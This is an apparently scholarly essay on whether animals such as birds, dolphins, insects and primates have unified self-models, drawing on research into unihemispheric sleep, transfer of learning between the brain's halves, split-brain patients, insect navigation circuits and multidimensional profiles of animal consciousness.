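The birds slept for only about 41 minutes a day in flight, mostly while circling upwards on rising air. When the left half of the brain slept more deeply, they circled left 65% of the time and right 9% of the time. The pattern reversed when the right half slept more deeply. This would put the open eye on the inside of the turn, where it could watch for other birds. The researchers inferred this from the recordings and did not film the eyes.

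Frigatebirds also slept with both halves of the brain at once and kept gliding. They evidently don't need a waking hemisphere to control their wings, perhaps because lower parts of the brain can control them. So an animal's ability to fly or swim with one half asleep doesn't show that the waking half holds a model of the whole body.

### Dolphins that stay on watch

A better sign is whether a half-asleep animal can still perform a learned task. Ridgway, Carder and Finneran (2006), in *Dolphin continuous auditory vigilance for five days*, played two dolphins a half-second tone every 30 seconds. At random intervals of 4 to 24 minutes, a 1.5-second tone replaced the usual one, and the dolphin had about 20 seconds to press a paddle. Each session lasted 120 continuous hours.

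The male, Wen, detected 97%, 87% and 99% of the long tones in his three sessions. The female, Say, detected 93% and 96% in her two. They responded more slowly at night, but were no slower overall on the fifth day than on the first. About half of the misses in Wen's worst session came on its last night, when he ignored every long tone for four hours and appeared to be asleep.

In *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days without Interruption*, Branstetter, Finneran and colleagues (2012) gave dolphins a more active task. The dolphins had to search the edge of their pen with clicks and report artificial echoes, which could come from any of eight places. Over three five-day sessions, Say found at least 96% of the targets and a male called Nay found 75% to 86%. Say then worked for 15 days with almost no errors. The researchers had planned 30 days, but a storm ended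 the experiment.

The two halves of a dolphin's brain may have taken turns doing the task, which would mean that each could do it alone. But neither experiment recorded brain activity, and Branstetter and colleagues acknowledge that they lack physiological evidence for this explanation. The targets were minutes apart, so a dolphin could instead have dozed with one half and woken completely whenever it noticed a target.

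### How the halves are connected

Birds have no corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres in most mammals. Smaller bundles of fibres, such as the anterior commissure, connect their hemispheres instead. Dolphins have a corpus callosum, but it is small for the size of their brains. Ridgway and colleagues list this as one of several signs that a dolphin's hemispheres are partly independent, along with the complete crossing of the optic nerves and the ability to move each eye separately.

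Because the nerves from the eyes cross, experimenters can send a picture mainly to one half of the brain by covering one eye. But *Brain Lateralization and Cognitive Capacity* points out that some signals from each eye also reach the half on the same side, and that the bundles connecting the halves carry information between them. A test with one eye covered can therefore show which half received most of the information, but not that the other half received none.

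Some people born without a corpus callosum can still pass information about touch between the hemispheres, and brain scans show unusual tracts that could carry it. A bird's brain also develops without a callosum, so it may be less divided than a human brain whose callosum was cut in surgery.

### What one half learns from the other

von Fersen, Schall and Güntürkün (2000), in *Visual lateralization of pattern discrimination in the bottlenose dolphin (Tursiops truncatus)*, taught a dolphin called Goliath to choose between pairs of patterns with one eye covered, then tested him on the same pairs with the other eye. To measure transfer, they subtracted the number of trials the second eye needed from the number the first eye had needed. Transfer appeared better from the left eye to the right than in the other direction, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

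Even that difference may be misleading, because Goliath learned faster with his right eye anyway. Suppose he needed 60 trials to learn a pair with the left eye and 40 with the right. Even if nothing transferred, going from left to right would score 60 − 40 = 20, while going from right to left would score −20. *Visual lateralization in the bottlenose dolphin (Tursiops truncatus)* (Yaman, von Fersen and colleagues, 2003) reports the same right-eye advantage in three more dolphins but no significant difference between the two directions of transfer. With three animals, only a very large difference would have been significant.

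Ridgway's later work on vigilance relates more directly to sleep. According to Yong's *Dolphins stay alert after five straight days of round-the-clock vigilance* (2009), Ridgway's team taught two dolphins, Say and Nay, to whistle when they saw one vertical bar of light and to make a burst of clicks when they saw three horizontal bars. The team trained each eye separately at night, when the dolphins are usually half asleep. Ridgway expected a dolphin to respond only when it saw the lights with the eye connected to the half of the brain that had been awake in training, but the other half could also use what that half had learned. The learning could have passed between the halves during training or later, when both were awake.

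In some tasks, pigeons transfer less of what they learn from one eye to the other. *Asymmetric visual input and route recapitulation in homing pigeons* reports that birds that had learned a route home with one eye did not retrace it with the other. After switching eyes, those that had learned with the left eye first flew closer to their old route than those that had learned with the right. To follow a route, a pigeon must recognise each landmark and remember which way to go next. Perhaps the half of the brain served by the second eye recognised some landmarks but couldn't recall which way to go from them.

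Information can also change as it passes between the halves of the brain. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* describes monkeys in which surgeons had cut the optic nerve fibres that cross to the opposite side, so that each eye sent signals to only one half. In one study, monkeys that had learned to choose a shape using one eye preferred its mirror image when using the other, although later studies found no transfer between the eyes, rather than a reversal. This could be a serious problem for a self-model, because an animal that confuses left with right might protect the wrong limb.

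### When the halves of a pigeon's brain disagree

In *When One Hemisphere Takes Control*, Adam and Güntürkün (2009) created a conflict between the two halves of the pigeon brain to see which would take control. They trained 14 pigeons with one eye covered at a time. One half of a bird's brain might learn to peck at red and avoid green, for example, while the other learned to peck at cyan and avoid magenta. The bird was then tested with both eyes open. In some tests it saw red, which the first half had learned to peck, together with magenta, which the second half had learned to avoid. In others it saw green and cyan together, which reversed the conflict.

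Four pigeons mainly followed what the right half had learned, and two mainly followed the left. This control by one half is called metacontrol. Pigeons have no corpus callosum, so one half may inhibit the other through smaller connections. In the remaining eight birds, neither half clearly dominated. The halves may have shared control, or the training may have transferred between them, so that each half had learned both pairs of colours and had no clear preference.

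Having both eyes open also made the pigeons worse at the original colours, even though these involved no conflict. The researchers scored the birds by comparing their pecks at good and bad colours, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. The birds averaged about 0.97 with one eye open and 0.87 to 0.90 with both. The half of the brain that hadn't learned a pair of colours probably interfered with the half that had.

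*Dynamics and development of interhemispheric conflict solving in pigeons*, from January 2025, reports that covering one eye did not settle a conflict in favour of the half that could still see. Pigeons showed a slight trend towards the left half's colours with only the right eye open, and no preference with only the left eye open. If each half acted only on its own training, they should have preferred the seeing half's colours in both cases. Either the colour training had transferred between the halves, or the half with less visual input could still influence the choice. Both explanations require more communication than the route experiment suggests.

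These birds were also pigeons, not crows. Crows have the same basic wiring, but intelligent birds could still differ from pigeons in how much information their hemispheres share.

### Split-brain patients

After surgeons cut the corpus callosum, patients can name what one half of the brain saw but can only draw what the other half saw. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry took such results as evidence that these patients have two separate conscious experiences.

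In 2017 Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged this view with a study of two patients. Both patients could report that an object had appeared on either side of their vision, and roughly where, whether they answered in words or with either hand. On the classic view, they should have done much worse when the half of the brain that saw the object did not control the response. But the patients could not reliably say whether two objects on opposite sides were the same. Pinto, Villa and colleagues concluded in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that automatic processes are split in such patients while conscious processes remain unified.

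Pinto's results don't establish that each patient's experience was unified. Lower parts of the brain, which the surgery leaves intact, may carry simple information about location from one half to the other. One half can also cue the other through the body they share, for example by moving the eyes towards an object. Still, the patients could use information from either side to control either hand, so the operation had not divided them into two independently acting people.

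Recent work suggests that very few callosal fibres are enough for normal integration between the hemispheres. Santander, Bekir and colleagues studied adults whose corpus callosum had been partly or completely cut, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025). Patients with some of the callosum left showed no behavioural signs of disconnection, even when only a centimetre remained at the back. Brain scans also showed widespread coordination between the hemispheres, which broke down only in patients with complete cuts. A dolphin's small callosum is therefore weak evidence that its hemispheres are poorly integrated.

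However, coordinated activity does not prove that the two halves are communicating. An abstract from a Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting reports that some networks for sensation and movement still appear coordinated after a complete cut, even though the patients show signs of disconnection. The researchers are investigating whether both halves are just reacting to the same input. The halves of a dolphin's brain also share a body and surroundings, so recordings alone could make them look better connected than they are.

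### One self-model, two, or one that weakens

Perhaps a bird or dolphin has a single self-model that either half of the brain can use. The dolphin results fit this idea best, because what the dolphins learned with one eye was available to the other, and they stayed on watch for days. But they had learned about lights and sounds, not about themselves. The mirror tests on dolphins and magpies don't show whether the two halves share knowledge about the self, because the animals had both eyes uncovered.

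Another possibility is that each half has its own self-model, and that the two take turns during sleep and cooperate when both halves are awake. Pigeons make this plausible, since one half sometimes takes over a decision, and a pigeon that learns a route with one eye only partly remembers it when using the other. But two halves that know different colours could still share information about the body. If the two self-models constantly updated each other, anything one half learned about the animal could soon guide all its behaviour. Together they would then count as a unified self-model, and would differ in practice from a single model only when updates failed to pass between them.

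The third possibility is a single self-model that becomes less unified as communication between the halves declines. Sleep in frigatebirds varies continuously from symmetrical to almost completely one-sided, and pigeons transfer only some information between the halves. The surgical patients suggest that the decline may not be smooth, because integration survived the loss of most of the callosum and failed once the rest was gone. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in another abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, takes such patients as evidence for integrated information theory, which predicts that one conscious mind should abruptly become two when the connection gets too weak. But surgery cuts fibres, whereas sleep leaves them in place and changes the activity at one end, so unity might decline differently in a sleeping bird.

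The existing evidence best fits an account in which lower parts of the brain coordinate the body whatever the hemispheres are doing, while learned information crosses between the hemispheres to varying degrees. The evidence doesn't show whether information about the animal itself crosses more easily than other information.

An experiment could test this by teaching one half of the brain which of two lights the animal controls. A pigeon with one eye covered would see a blue light that moved when it turned its head and a green light that replayed earlier movements. It would earn food by pecking at the one it controlled. The experimenter would then switch the cover to the other eye, stop both lights and let the bird choose. Because neither light would be moving, the bird could not use the newly uncovered eye to work out which one it had controlled. For comparison, other pigeons would learn that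 one light brought food whether or not they controlled it.

If the pigeons chose correctly from the first trial, the second half of the brain would have access to what the first had learned about the animal's actions. If they had to relearn the task, the halves would be storing that information separately. Partial success would suggest that unity is a matter of degree, especially if birds did better after more time with both eyes open.

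A bird with two self-models could also succeed immediately if they shared updates quickly. To distinguish this from a single self-model, the experimenter could teach the bird that it controls the blue light when only its left eye is uncovered and the green light when only its right eye is, then uncover both. A bird with two self-models might consistently follow what one half of its brain had learned, as six of Adam and Güntürkün's pigeons did with colours. A bird with one would more likely choose the light it had controlled most recently, unless it had learned that which light it controls depends on which eye is uncovered.

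An experimenter could teach one half of a dolphin's brain while the other slept, then test the animal after the halves had swapped but before both had been awake together. The experimenter would need to record activity in both halves throughout, because an open eye is only a rough guide to which half is awake.

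## Insects: how a very small brain joins body, heading and goal

Researchers can watch some of the integration happen in an insect's brain, whereas in birds and dolphins they have to infer from behaviour what passes between the two halves of the brain. The central complex, a group of connected structures in the middle of the insect brain, tracks which way the animal is facing and selects its direction of travel. A fruit fly's brain has somewhat more than 100,000 neurons, few enough for anatomists to map their connections one by one. Researchers can also film the activity of particular cells while the fly walks, and so observe an internal representation directly, which Barton and Barrett complain is impossible in most work on animal minds.

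### From heading to turn

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a ball inside a visual display. They found a single patch of active cells, or "bump", in a ring-shaped part of the central complex, and its position on the ring changed with the fly's heading. According to *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies*, the bump follows the most prominent thing in view. It also stays when that thing disappears and moves round the ring if the fly then turns, so it cannot be just a response to what the fly sees.

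Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, identified cells that move the bump in the dark. Some respond to clockwise turns and others to anticlockwise turns. Both kinds also signal the current heading and connect back to the ring slightly to one side of the bump, so a turn moves the bump around the ring. According to *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, the turning signal presumably includes efference copies of the fly's motor commands.

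In path integration, an animal combines its heading with the distance it has covered to work out where it is and which way leads back. Fruit flies seem to do this when they search around a bit of food they have just found (*From Photons to Behaviors*).

Suppose a fly walks 3 centimetres north (0°) from a drop of sugar. It turns 90° clockwise, which moves the bump from 0° to 90°, and walks another 4 centimetres. The sugar is now 5 centimetres away at 233°. To face it, the fly must turn 143° clockwise.

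The fly can find the direction of the turn by comparing the goal with two copies of its heading, one shifted clockwise and one shifted anticlockwise. The copy that matches the goal better determines which way it turns. If the shifts are 90° and the match is the cosine of the angle between copy and goal, then

turn = cos(goal − heading − 90°) − cos(goal − heading + 90°) = 2 sin(goal − heading)

where a positive result means a clockwise turn. With the goal at 233°, this gives the following.

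| Heading | Match of clockwise copy | Match of anticlockwise copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.60 | −0.60 | Turns clockwise |
| 203° | 0.50 | −0.50 | Still turns clockwise |
| 233° | 0 | 0 | Goes straight |
| 253° | −0.34 | 0.34 | Turns back anticlockwise |

The real circuit is more complicated, but when Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues mapped every neuron and connection in the central complex (*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, 2021), they found wiring suited to this kind of comparison. They also found wiring that could compute the fly's direction of travel, which differs from its heading when the fly slips sideways. A fly that moves 4 millimetres forward and 3 to the right has travelled about 37° to the right of where it was facing, so if it tracked only its heading, it would soon misjudge its position.

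A wiring diagram shows which cells can influence which others, but not what they compute in a moving animal. The evidence for the heading bump is therefore stronger than the evidence for the later steps that comes from anatomy alone. The details also vary between species. *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit* (Pabst, Gkanias and colleagues, 2024) had to update the heading differently from earlier fly models.

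### Flies that learn their own reach

A fly's heading changes from moment to moment, but its adult size is fixed because its hard outer skeleton cannot grow. Size varies between flies, partly because of how well they fed as larvae, so each fly has to learn its own size.

Tammo Krause, Laura Spindler and their colleagues studied this by giving flies gaps wider than a single step (Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, *Memory research*, 2019). Before climbing across, a fly lifts its forelegs over its head and makes searching movements. If the gap is far too wide, it normally turns away. Flies judge the width by parallax, the apparent shift of nearby objects as the fly moves (Triphan, Nern and colleagues, *A screen for constituents of motor control and decision making in Drosophila*, 2016).

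Flies raised in the dark tried to cross gaps that were far too wide significantly more often than flies raised with normal days and nights. Flies that saw artificially reduced parallax while learning made fewer attempts, as though they underestimated their own size. Flies would make this error if they measured themselves by how far the scene shifts as they walk. In another experiment, flies that spent three days in normal light and then 21 days in the dark made as many attempts as three-day-old flies.

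The Mainz researchers conclude that flies calibrate themselves once for life. The memory survived 21 days in the dark without further visual feedback, but this doesn't show that it would survive new feedback that contradicted it, which the fly might get after losing part of a leg.

Dürr, Arena and colleagues (2019) add in *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* that small flies give up on gaps that their larger siblings still try to cross. Newly hatched flies behave as if they were very large until they have walked around in the light, which corrects this without any climbing practice. What a fly learns by walking therefore affects how it behaves at a gap, as one would expect if walking and gap-crossing used a shared model of its body.

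The memory might still contain very little. Dürr and colleagues also simulated a six-legged robot, HECTOR, that learned which gates it could reach and fit through. Its knowledge of its own size consisted of an adjustable threshold on an output neuron. When the researchers shortened part of each leg by 10% or 30%, the robot learned a correspondingly shorter reach. The simulation is not a faithful model of the fly, because the robot learned from success and failure, which flies apparently don't need to do. But it shows that a single number can be enough to fit an animal's decisions to its size.

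### Bumblebees at narrow gaps

Bumblebees from the same colony vary a lot in size, so researchers can test whether large and small bees treat the same opening differently. Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, trained bees to fly through a tunnel between their hive and a feeding area. They occasionally blocked the tunnel with a wall that had a vertical gap. They used seven gap widths, from 20 to 60 millimetres, in random order, and removed the wall after each flight so that the bees would not get used to it.

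The researchers filmed over 400 flights by bees with wingspans of about 18 to 33 millimetres. A bee's wingspan is nearly twice its body length, so it takes up much less width when it flies sideways. Each bee first flew from side to side in front of the gap, and did so for longer if the gap was narrow. At gaps under 30 millimetres, all the bees turned completely sideways, while at 60 millimetres only the larger ones tended to turn.

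The angle of the turn depended on the ratio of the gap's width to the bee's wingspan, and a curve based on this ratio explained 82% of the variation. A bee with a 20-millimetre wingspan at a 30-millimetre gap should therefore turn about as far as one with a 30-millimetre wingspan at a 45-millimetre gap. This is better evidence of sensitivity to body size than the reedfish experiment, because the reedfish were all about the same length.

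In an experiment that had bees of different sizes fly through small gaps, every bee went through. The bees adjusted how they flew, but their wings still hit the edges in about 40% of flights through gaps as wide as their wingspan. A 2025 review, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues' *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, misreports this result, saying that larger bees avoided small gaps that smaller bees accepted.

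Ravi and colleagues point out that a bee could do this without an internal picture of its body. When it moves sideways, the edges of the gap sweep across its eyes, faster if the gap is close:

distance = sideways speed ÷ angular speed of the edges

width of gap ≈ distance × angle the gap fills

If the bee's brain measures speed in wingspans per second, its estimate of the gap's width is in wingspans too. Suppose the bee moves sideways at 4 wingspans a second and the gap's edges sweep past at 2 radians a second. The gap is then 2 wingspans away, and if it fills 0.6 radians of the bee's view, it is about 1.2 wingspans wide. The bee doesn't need to compare the gap with a stored width. Its brain still needs a measure of speed that experience has fitted to its body, so it has some information about the body's size, but that information could be as simple as HECTOR's threshold.

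The bees were experienced flyers, and earlier collisions may have helped to set this scale. Ravi and colleagues doubt that trial and error is the full explanation, because a bee would have to damage its wings many times to learn this way and cannot repair them.

### Barron and Klein's argument for a point of view

A fly or bee that steers like this represents the world in relation to its own position and heading. Barron and Klein, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), argue that insects therefore have subjective experience. In a later article for general readers, *What is it like to be a bee?*, they write that everyone agrees bees perform impressive computations, and ask whether bees also feel anything.

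They start from the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that the vertebrate midbrain is enough for experience without the cortex. In their account, the midbrain combines information from the senses and the body into a simulation of the animal moving through space. They claim that this simulation, made from the animal's own perspective, is enough for subjective experience. They conclude that insects also have the capacity for subjective experience, because structures in the insect brain do the same job.

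*The search for invertebrate consciousness* compares the insect central complex with the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps an animal orient towards objects. Both draw on several senses, model the moving animal in its environment and send signals to the systems that control movement. Because they are built very differently, the argument depends on what they do. Both are ancient within their lineages, so *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* traces the origins of experience to the Cambrian, more than 485 million years ago.

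Critics have mainly attacked the claim about vertebrates. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) argues that human experience requires the cortex. If so, the midbrain is not enough, and an insect structure that resembles it gives us no reason to infer experience. The biologist Jon Mallatt co-wrote a mostly supportive response to Klein and Barron's *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016). The response identifies the reliance on Merker's more controversial ideas as the main weakness, but suggests that the case can be made without some of them.

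Even if Merker were right about vertebrates, another problem would remain. Hardly anyone denies that bees keep track of their bodies in their surroundings, since they could not forage otherwise. The dispute is over whether it follows that they feel anything. The robot HECTOR coordinates its legs using a model of its whole body, and in simulations it can disconnect this model from its motors and use it to test a movement before making it. If an integrated, self-centred representation were sufficient for experience, HECTOR would be a candidate too. Barron and Klein could say that the robot lacks something else, such as needs of its own, but then integration alone would not be sufficient.

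Chittka and colleagues object that arguments from robots count against vertebrates as much as against insects. This is a good reason not to hold insects to a stricter standard, but it doesn't show that integration produces experience. Their case for insect experience draws on several kinds of evidence, including emotion-like states, attention and sleep, and they conclude only that such experience is plausible.

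Klein and Barron (2016) answered their early critics in *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*. As the subtitle, "Crawling around the hard problem of consciousness", suggests, they do not claim to explain why any physical process should come with experience. It would be unfair to demand this of a theory about insects, since nobody can explain it. But they still need a reason to think that this particular kind of processing is enough for experience, and the disagreement over the midbrain leaves that reason in doubt.

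Whether insects have self-models doesn't depend on who is right, since a self-model need not be conscious.

### Unified control without a unified self-model

A ship's compass shows which way the ship is facing, but it doesn't represent the ship. It doesn't need to, because it is fixed to the only ship whose course it affects. The bump of activity in a fly's central complex may work the same way. It represents a direction, which is the fly's own because the cells are in that fly and influence its legs. Similarly, path integration can estimate position without anything in the brain representing whose position it is.

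The fly has self-models in the weak sense, since it uses representations of its heading and reach to guide its behaviour. It also combines its heading and movement to keep track of its position, but both belong to the single task of finding its way. A representation of the fly as one individual would go further. It would treat heading, position and reach as facts about the same animal, and make each available to any decision that needed it.

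The central complex provides unified control. It combines what the fly sees with how it has moved and where it is going, and sets one course for the whole body. Hulse and colleagues also found pathways through which the fly's internal state could affect which action it selects. A unified self-model would require more, because a system can steer the whole body using only the few facts about it that steering requires.

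The memory for body size is the most promising place to look for a more unified self-model. Dürr and colleagues locate it in the protocerebral bridge, a part of the central complex also involved in navigation. But two kinds of information can be stored in the same structure without affecting each other, and the circuit that uses the size memory is still unknown.

Researchers could find out by letting flies choose between two routes to a goal, a direct one with a gap and a longer one without. They would raise some flies normally and others with reduced parallax, so that the latter underestimated their reach. If the size memory affected only climbing, both groups would set off along the direct route, but the reduced-parallax flies would turn back at the gap more often. If the memory was also available for navigation, those flies should choose the longer route from the start, as long as they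 could see the gap from there. Testing both groups on two routes without gaps would show whether they walk equally well when size doesn't matter.

Evidence on other aspects of the self is weaker and comes from other insects. Honeybees left difficult visual tasks more often than easy ones, which improved their success rate, and they transferred this behaviour to a new task. Chittka and colleagues, who review the experiment, accept that learned associations might explain the result. Paper wasps, which recognise one another's faces, touched a mirror more when they had a visible mark on their own face, but did not direct their grooming at the mark. No experiment has connected these findings with heading or body size. The insect evidence therefore supports unified control and a few partly joined self-models, but not yet a unified self-model.

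Even so, the fruit fly combines its senses, movements and goals into one course of action with little more than 100,000 neurons, and the honeybee does so with about a million, so this kind of integration does not require high intelligence. Coordinated behavior in an octopus or a dolphin is therefore weak evidence that intelligence gave the animal a special kind of unity. If intelligence makes a difference, it is more likely to affect which facts about itself an animal can combine, for example whether it can use a memory of what it did yesterday to judge what its body can do today.

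## Comparing species on several dimensions instead of one scale

If intelligence affects which facts about itself an animal can combine, that should show up when we compare species. How species rank on self-representation, however, depends on the test. Cleaner wrasse pass the mark test far more reliably than gorillas, yet gorillas almost always take their own weight off a lid they want to open. Scrub-jays remember how long ago they hid their food, while rhesus monkeys, which keep track of their own knowledge, failed a similar test.

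### Why a single ranking misleads

To turn several tests into one ranking, someone has to decide how much each test counts. Suppose gorillas score 0.2 for recognising themselves and 0.9 for taking their bodies into account, while wrasse score 0.9 and 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) If recognition has weight *w* and the body has weight 1 − *w*, then

gorilla = 0.2*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

wrasse = 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*)

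The gorilla ranks first if the weight *w* is below about 0.42, and the wrasse does if it is higher. No experiment can determine what *w* should be. Without choosing weights, we can rank one species above another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one.

Birch and colleagues make the same point about consciousness. Doctors have long placed patients on a single scale from coma to full wakefulness, and critics object that this hides important differences among them. Differences between species are probably greater still. Elephants, for instance, likely have a much richer experience of smell than people do, but a less detailed experience of sight.

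### What the main schemes count

In *Self-awareness in animals*, the philosopher David DeGrazia (2009) argues that there are several kinds of self-awareness. The most basic is bodily self-awareness, an awareness of one's body as different from its surroundings, connected with certain feelings and under one's control. Social self-awareness is awareness of one's position in relationships, which a monkey needs to return an ally's help. Introspective self-awareness is awareness of one's own mental states, such as being unsure of an answer. In a later chapter, *Animal Self-Awareness*, DeGrazia adds narrative identity, the understanding of one's life as something like a story. He thinks this kind is the most likely to be unique to humans, but leaves open whether apes and cetaceans have it.

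DeGrazia's scheme doesn't let us test for unity separately from self-awareness. He imagines a creature that finds food, finds water and avoids harm through three automatic responses. He says it lacks bodily self-awareness because it has no "integrated, internal model of itself within a broader world". So, as in Metzinger's account, any animal with even the most basic self-awareness has a unified model by definition. DeGrazia also treats awareness of the body and of agency as one kind of self-awareness, although an animal might have one without the other.

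Birch and colleagues use five dimensions:

- perceptual richness, or how much detail an animal experiences
- evaluative richness, or how finely it weighs good against bad, as when rats put up with more cold for sweeter water
- unity at a single time
- unity across time
- selfhood

Unity and selfhood are separate dimensions here, but the tests of unity mostly measure whether an animal shares information about the outside world, for example between its eyes or its senses. An animal could therefore do well on both dimensions even if nothing connected its knowledge of its body to its knowledge of its past.

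The selfhood dimension is also too broad for this purpose. It covers the mark test, body-as-obstacle tasks and a test of whether animals use their own experience to predict what others will do. In one study, only apes that had learned firsthand that a barrier was opaque expected that another individual couldn't see through it. A single selfhood score would hide that dogs fail the mark test but pass a body-as-obstacle task by stepping off the mat they are standing on.

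In *Profiles of animal consciousness*, Dung and Newen (2023) score ten dimensions from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). They separate a unified experience of the world from a unified experience of oneself, which is closer to what we need. However, they test for the second using bodily awareness, the mark test, memory for events and planning. A wrasse that recognised its face would earn points for a unified self even if nobody had tested whether that ability was connected to anything else. Dung and Newen measure the experience of agency by whether animals can hold back a response or wait for a better reward. An animal could pass these tests of self-control without registering what it had caused.

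A 2025 review, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, applies the five dimensions to the crow family. It suggests that a partly divided mind might help a bird by letting it watch for predators with one eye while looking for food with the other. It gives no numerical scores. According to the review, researchers would need a clearer scale before they could score evaluative richness.

### How to build a profile

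The dimensions of a profile should be narrow enough that different abilities don't end up in the same score. For self-models, reasonable dimensions are self-recognition and an animal's representations of its own body, agency, knowledge and past, with a sixth for how well these five are integrated. Researchers should choose the tests for each dimension before looking at the results, so that they aren't tempted to count whatever a favourite species does well.

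The table below grades the evidence in each cell. "Strong" means that several animals succeeded, controls dealt with the main simpler explanations, and more than one research group has reported success. "Contested" means that a positive result doesn't meet all these conditions, even if nobody has publicly disputed it. "Absent" means that several animals failed a test suited to their senses and interests, and no study found success. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described so far covers that cell. These grades rate only the evidence, so an animal with a contested result may still have the ability in full.

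Dung and Newen treat missing evidence differently. They start every score at 0 and raise it only when there is evidence, to avoid attributing human-like experience to animals too quickly. They acknowledge that the results are probably underestimates. Every species gets 0 for the intensity of its pains and pleasures, because nobody knows how to compare intensity between species. Rodents also get 0 for a unified experience of themselves at a given time, partly because Dung and Newen knew of no relevant evidence that rodents are aware of their bodies. But rats can pick the only hole they fit through without touching it first, which is at least some evidence of body awareness. Readers could easily mistake a 0 given for lack of research for a sign that researchers had looked and found nothing.

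Each row should also describe a single species where possible. Dung and Newen warn that if one species has part of an ability and a related species has the rest, combining them describes an animal that doesn't exist. Even close relatives can differ. For example, scrub-jays store food where they expect to go without breakfast, but a similar experiment did not find this in Canada jays.

### Seven species compared

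| Species | Recognition | Body | Agency | Own knowledge | Own past | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Strong | Contested | Contested | Strong | Contested | Untested |
| Eurasian magpie | Contested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Contested | Untested |
| Bottlenose dolphin | Strong | Contested | Untested | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Asian elephant | Contested | Contested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
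| Octopus | Untested | Contested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Cleaner wrasse | Contested | Contested | Untested | Untested | Contested | Contested |
| Honeybee | Untested | Untested | Untested | Contested | Untested | Untested |

Some of these grades are close calls. The dolphin's "strong" grade for recognition relies heavily on one well-controlled study in which three of four animals succeeded. The chimpanzee's "strong" grade for judging its own knowledge relies on several studies of apes. DeGrazia cites one with 26 great apes, eight of them chimpanzees, whose author concluded that the apes knew they could be wrong. But the best-controlled experiments of this kind used rhesus monkeys.

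If the grading did not require more than one research group, the chimpanzee's grade for agency, the octopus's for its body and the wrasse's for recognition would all rise to "strong".

No species earns a "strong" rating for remembering its own past. Magpies have passed a what-where-when memory test, and dolphins can repeat what they just did, but neither result shows that the animal remembers the event as part of its own past. Dung and Newen give primates the top score on this dimension, but note that researchers disagree about how far primates can mentally revisit their past.

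The table would have fewer gaps if each row combined related species. Findings on hooded crows would fill the body cell in the magpie row, findings on cuttlefish would fill the memory cell in the octopus row, and findings on bumblebees would fill the body cell in the honeybee row.

### Reading the table

Of the 42 cells, 22 are untested and none is "absent". The ravens' failure on the mark test is the closest result to an "absent" in the crow family.

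Adding up the grades would rank species partly by how much they have been tested. If "strong" counted as 2, "contested" as 1 and "untested" as 0, the chimpanzee would score 7, the dolphin 6, the wrasse 4, the magpie and elephant 2 each, and the octopus and honeybee 1 each. The elephant would rank below the wrasse mainly because researchers have run fewer of these tests on elephants. If each untested cell could score anywhere from 0 to 2, the octopus's total would lie between 1 and 11 and the chimpanzee's between 7 and 9, so the evidence so far doesn't establish which of the two has the richer self-model.

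The table also can't show which dimensions vary independently. To show that two abilities do, we would need one species that has only the first and another that has only the second, and we can't assume a species lacks an ability it hasn't been tested for. For some pairs, other species provide half of this evidence. Dogs take their bodies into account but fail the mark test, and rhesus monkeys can pick out the cursor they control but don't normally recognise themselves in mirrors. Nobody has yet found an animal that clearly recognises itself but cannot take its body into account or tell what it is causing.

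The agency column has the fewest results, all from the chimpanzee, but researchers could fill much of it by adapting the cursor task to other species. The evidence for integration is the weakest because both results have simpler explanations and no standard test exists. The dolphin Elele remembered which part of her body she had used, but a stored command to her muscles would explain this. The wrasse's grades for integration and body both come from the experiment in which fish seemed to check their size in a mirror before deciding whether to fight, so the two grades are not independent evidence.

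Testing integration is also more work, because researchers need two tasks the same animal can do. So far the octopus and the honeybee have a positive result in only one column each. The chimpanzee is a better candidate. Researchers could fit one with a light pack that is wider than it feels, let it see the pack in a mirror, then remove the mirror and offer it a narrow door and a wide one. If it chose the wide door from the first trial, but showed no preference when it hadn't seen the pack, it would be using what it learned from its reflection to judge where its body could go.

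A 1973 frog experiment, which DeGrazia describes, shows what a failure of integration can look like. After surgeons rewired part of a frog's brain, it confused left and right when it snapped at prey but not when it walked around obstacles. The systems controlling these two behaviors evidently used separate visual information. The split affected how the frog perceived its surroundings, but a similar split in what an animal knows about itself would count as "absent" in the integration column.

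### Objections to profiles

#### The dimensions may not be independent

*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* suggests that a sense of self may require an animal to integrate its senses. Remembering one's past may require some awareness of one's own mind. If so, a profile might count the same ability twice. Birch and colleagues reply that dimensions can be correlated as long as they are different concepts, and that a correlation would be an interesting discovery. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022) adds that parts of consciousness that normally go together can occur separately. For example, people who lose their sight because of brain damage can still feel pain and hear.

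This answers the objection as long as nobody adds the scores on each dimension into a single total. It is less reassuring about self-models, because we can infer little from the loss of sight about whether an animal could lose track of its past and still know its body.

#### The choice of dimensions reflects human priorities

People care about recognising themselves, knowing what they know and remembering their lives, so they look for these abilities in animals. The tests can also favour some species. De Waal notes that if we took the mark test literally, only animals with hands, trunks or flexible necks could have a self-concept. According to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (November 2025), standard laboratory tests of consciousness often require a lot of training and may not suit an animal's natural behaviour.

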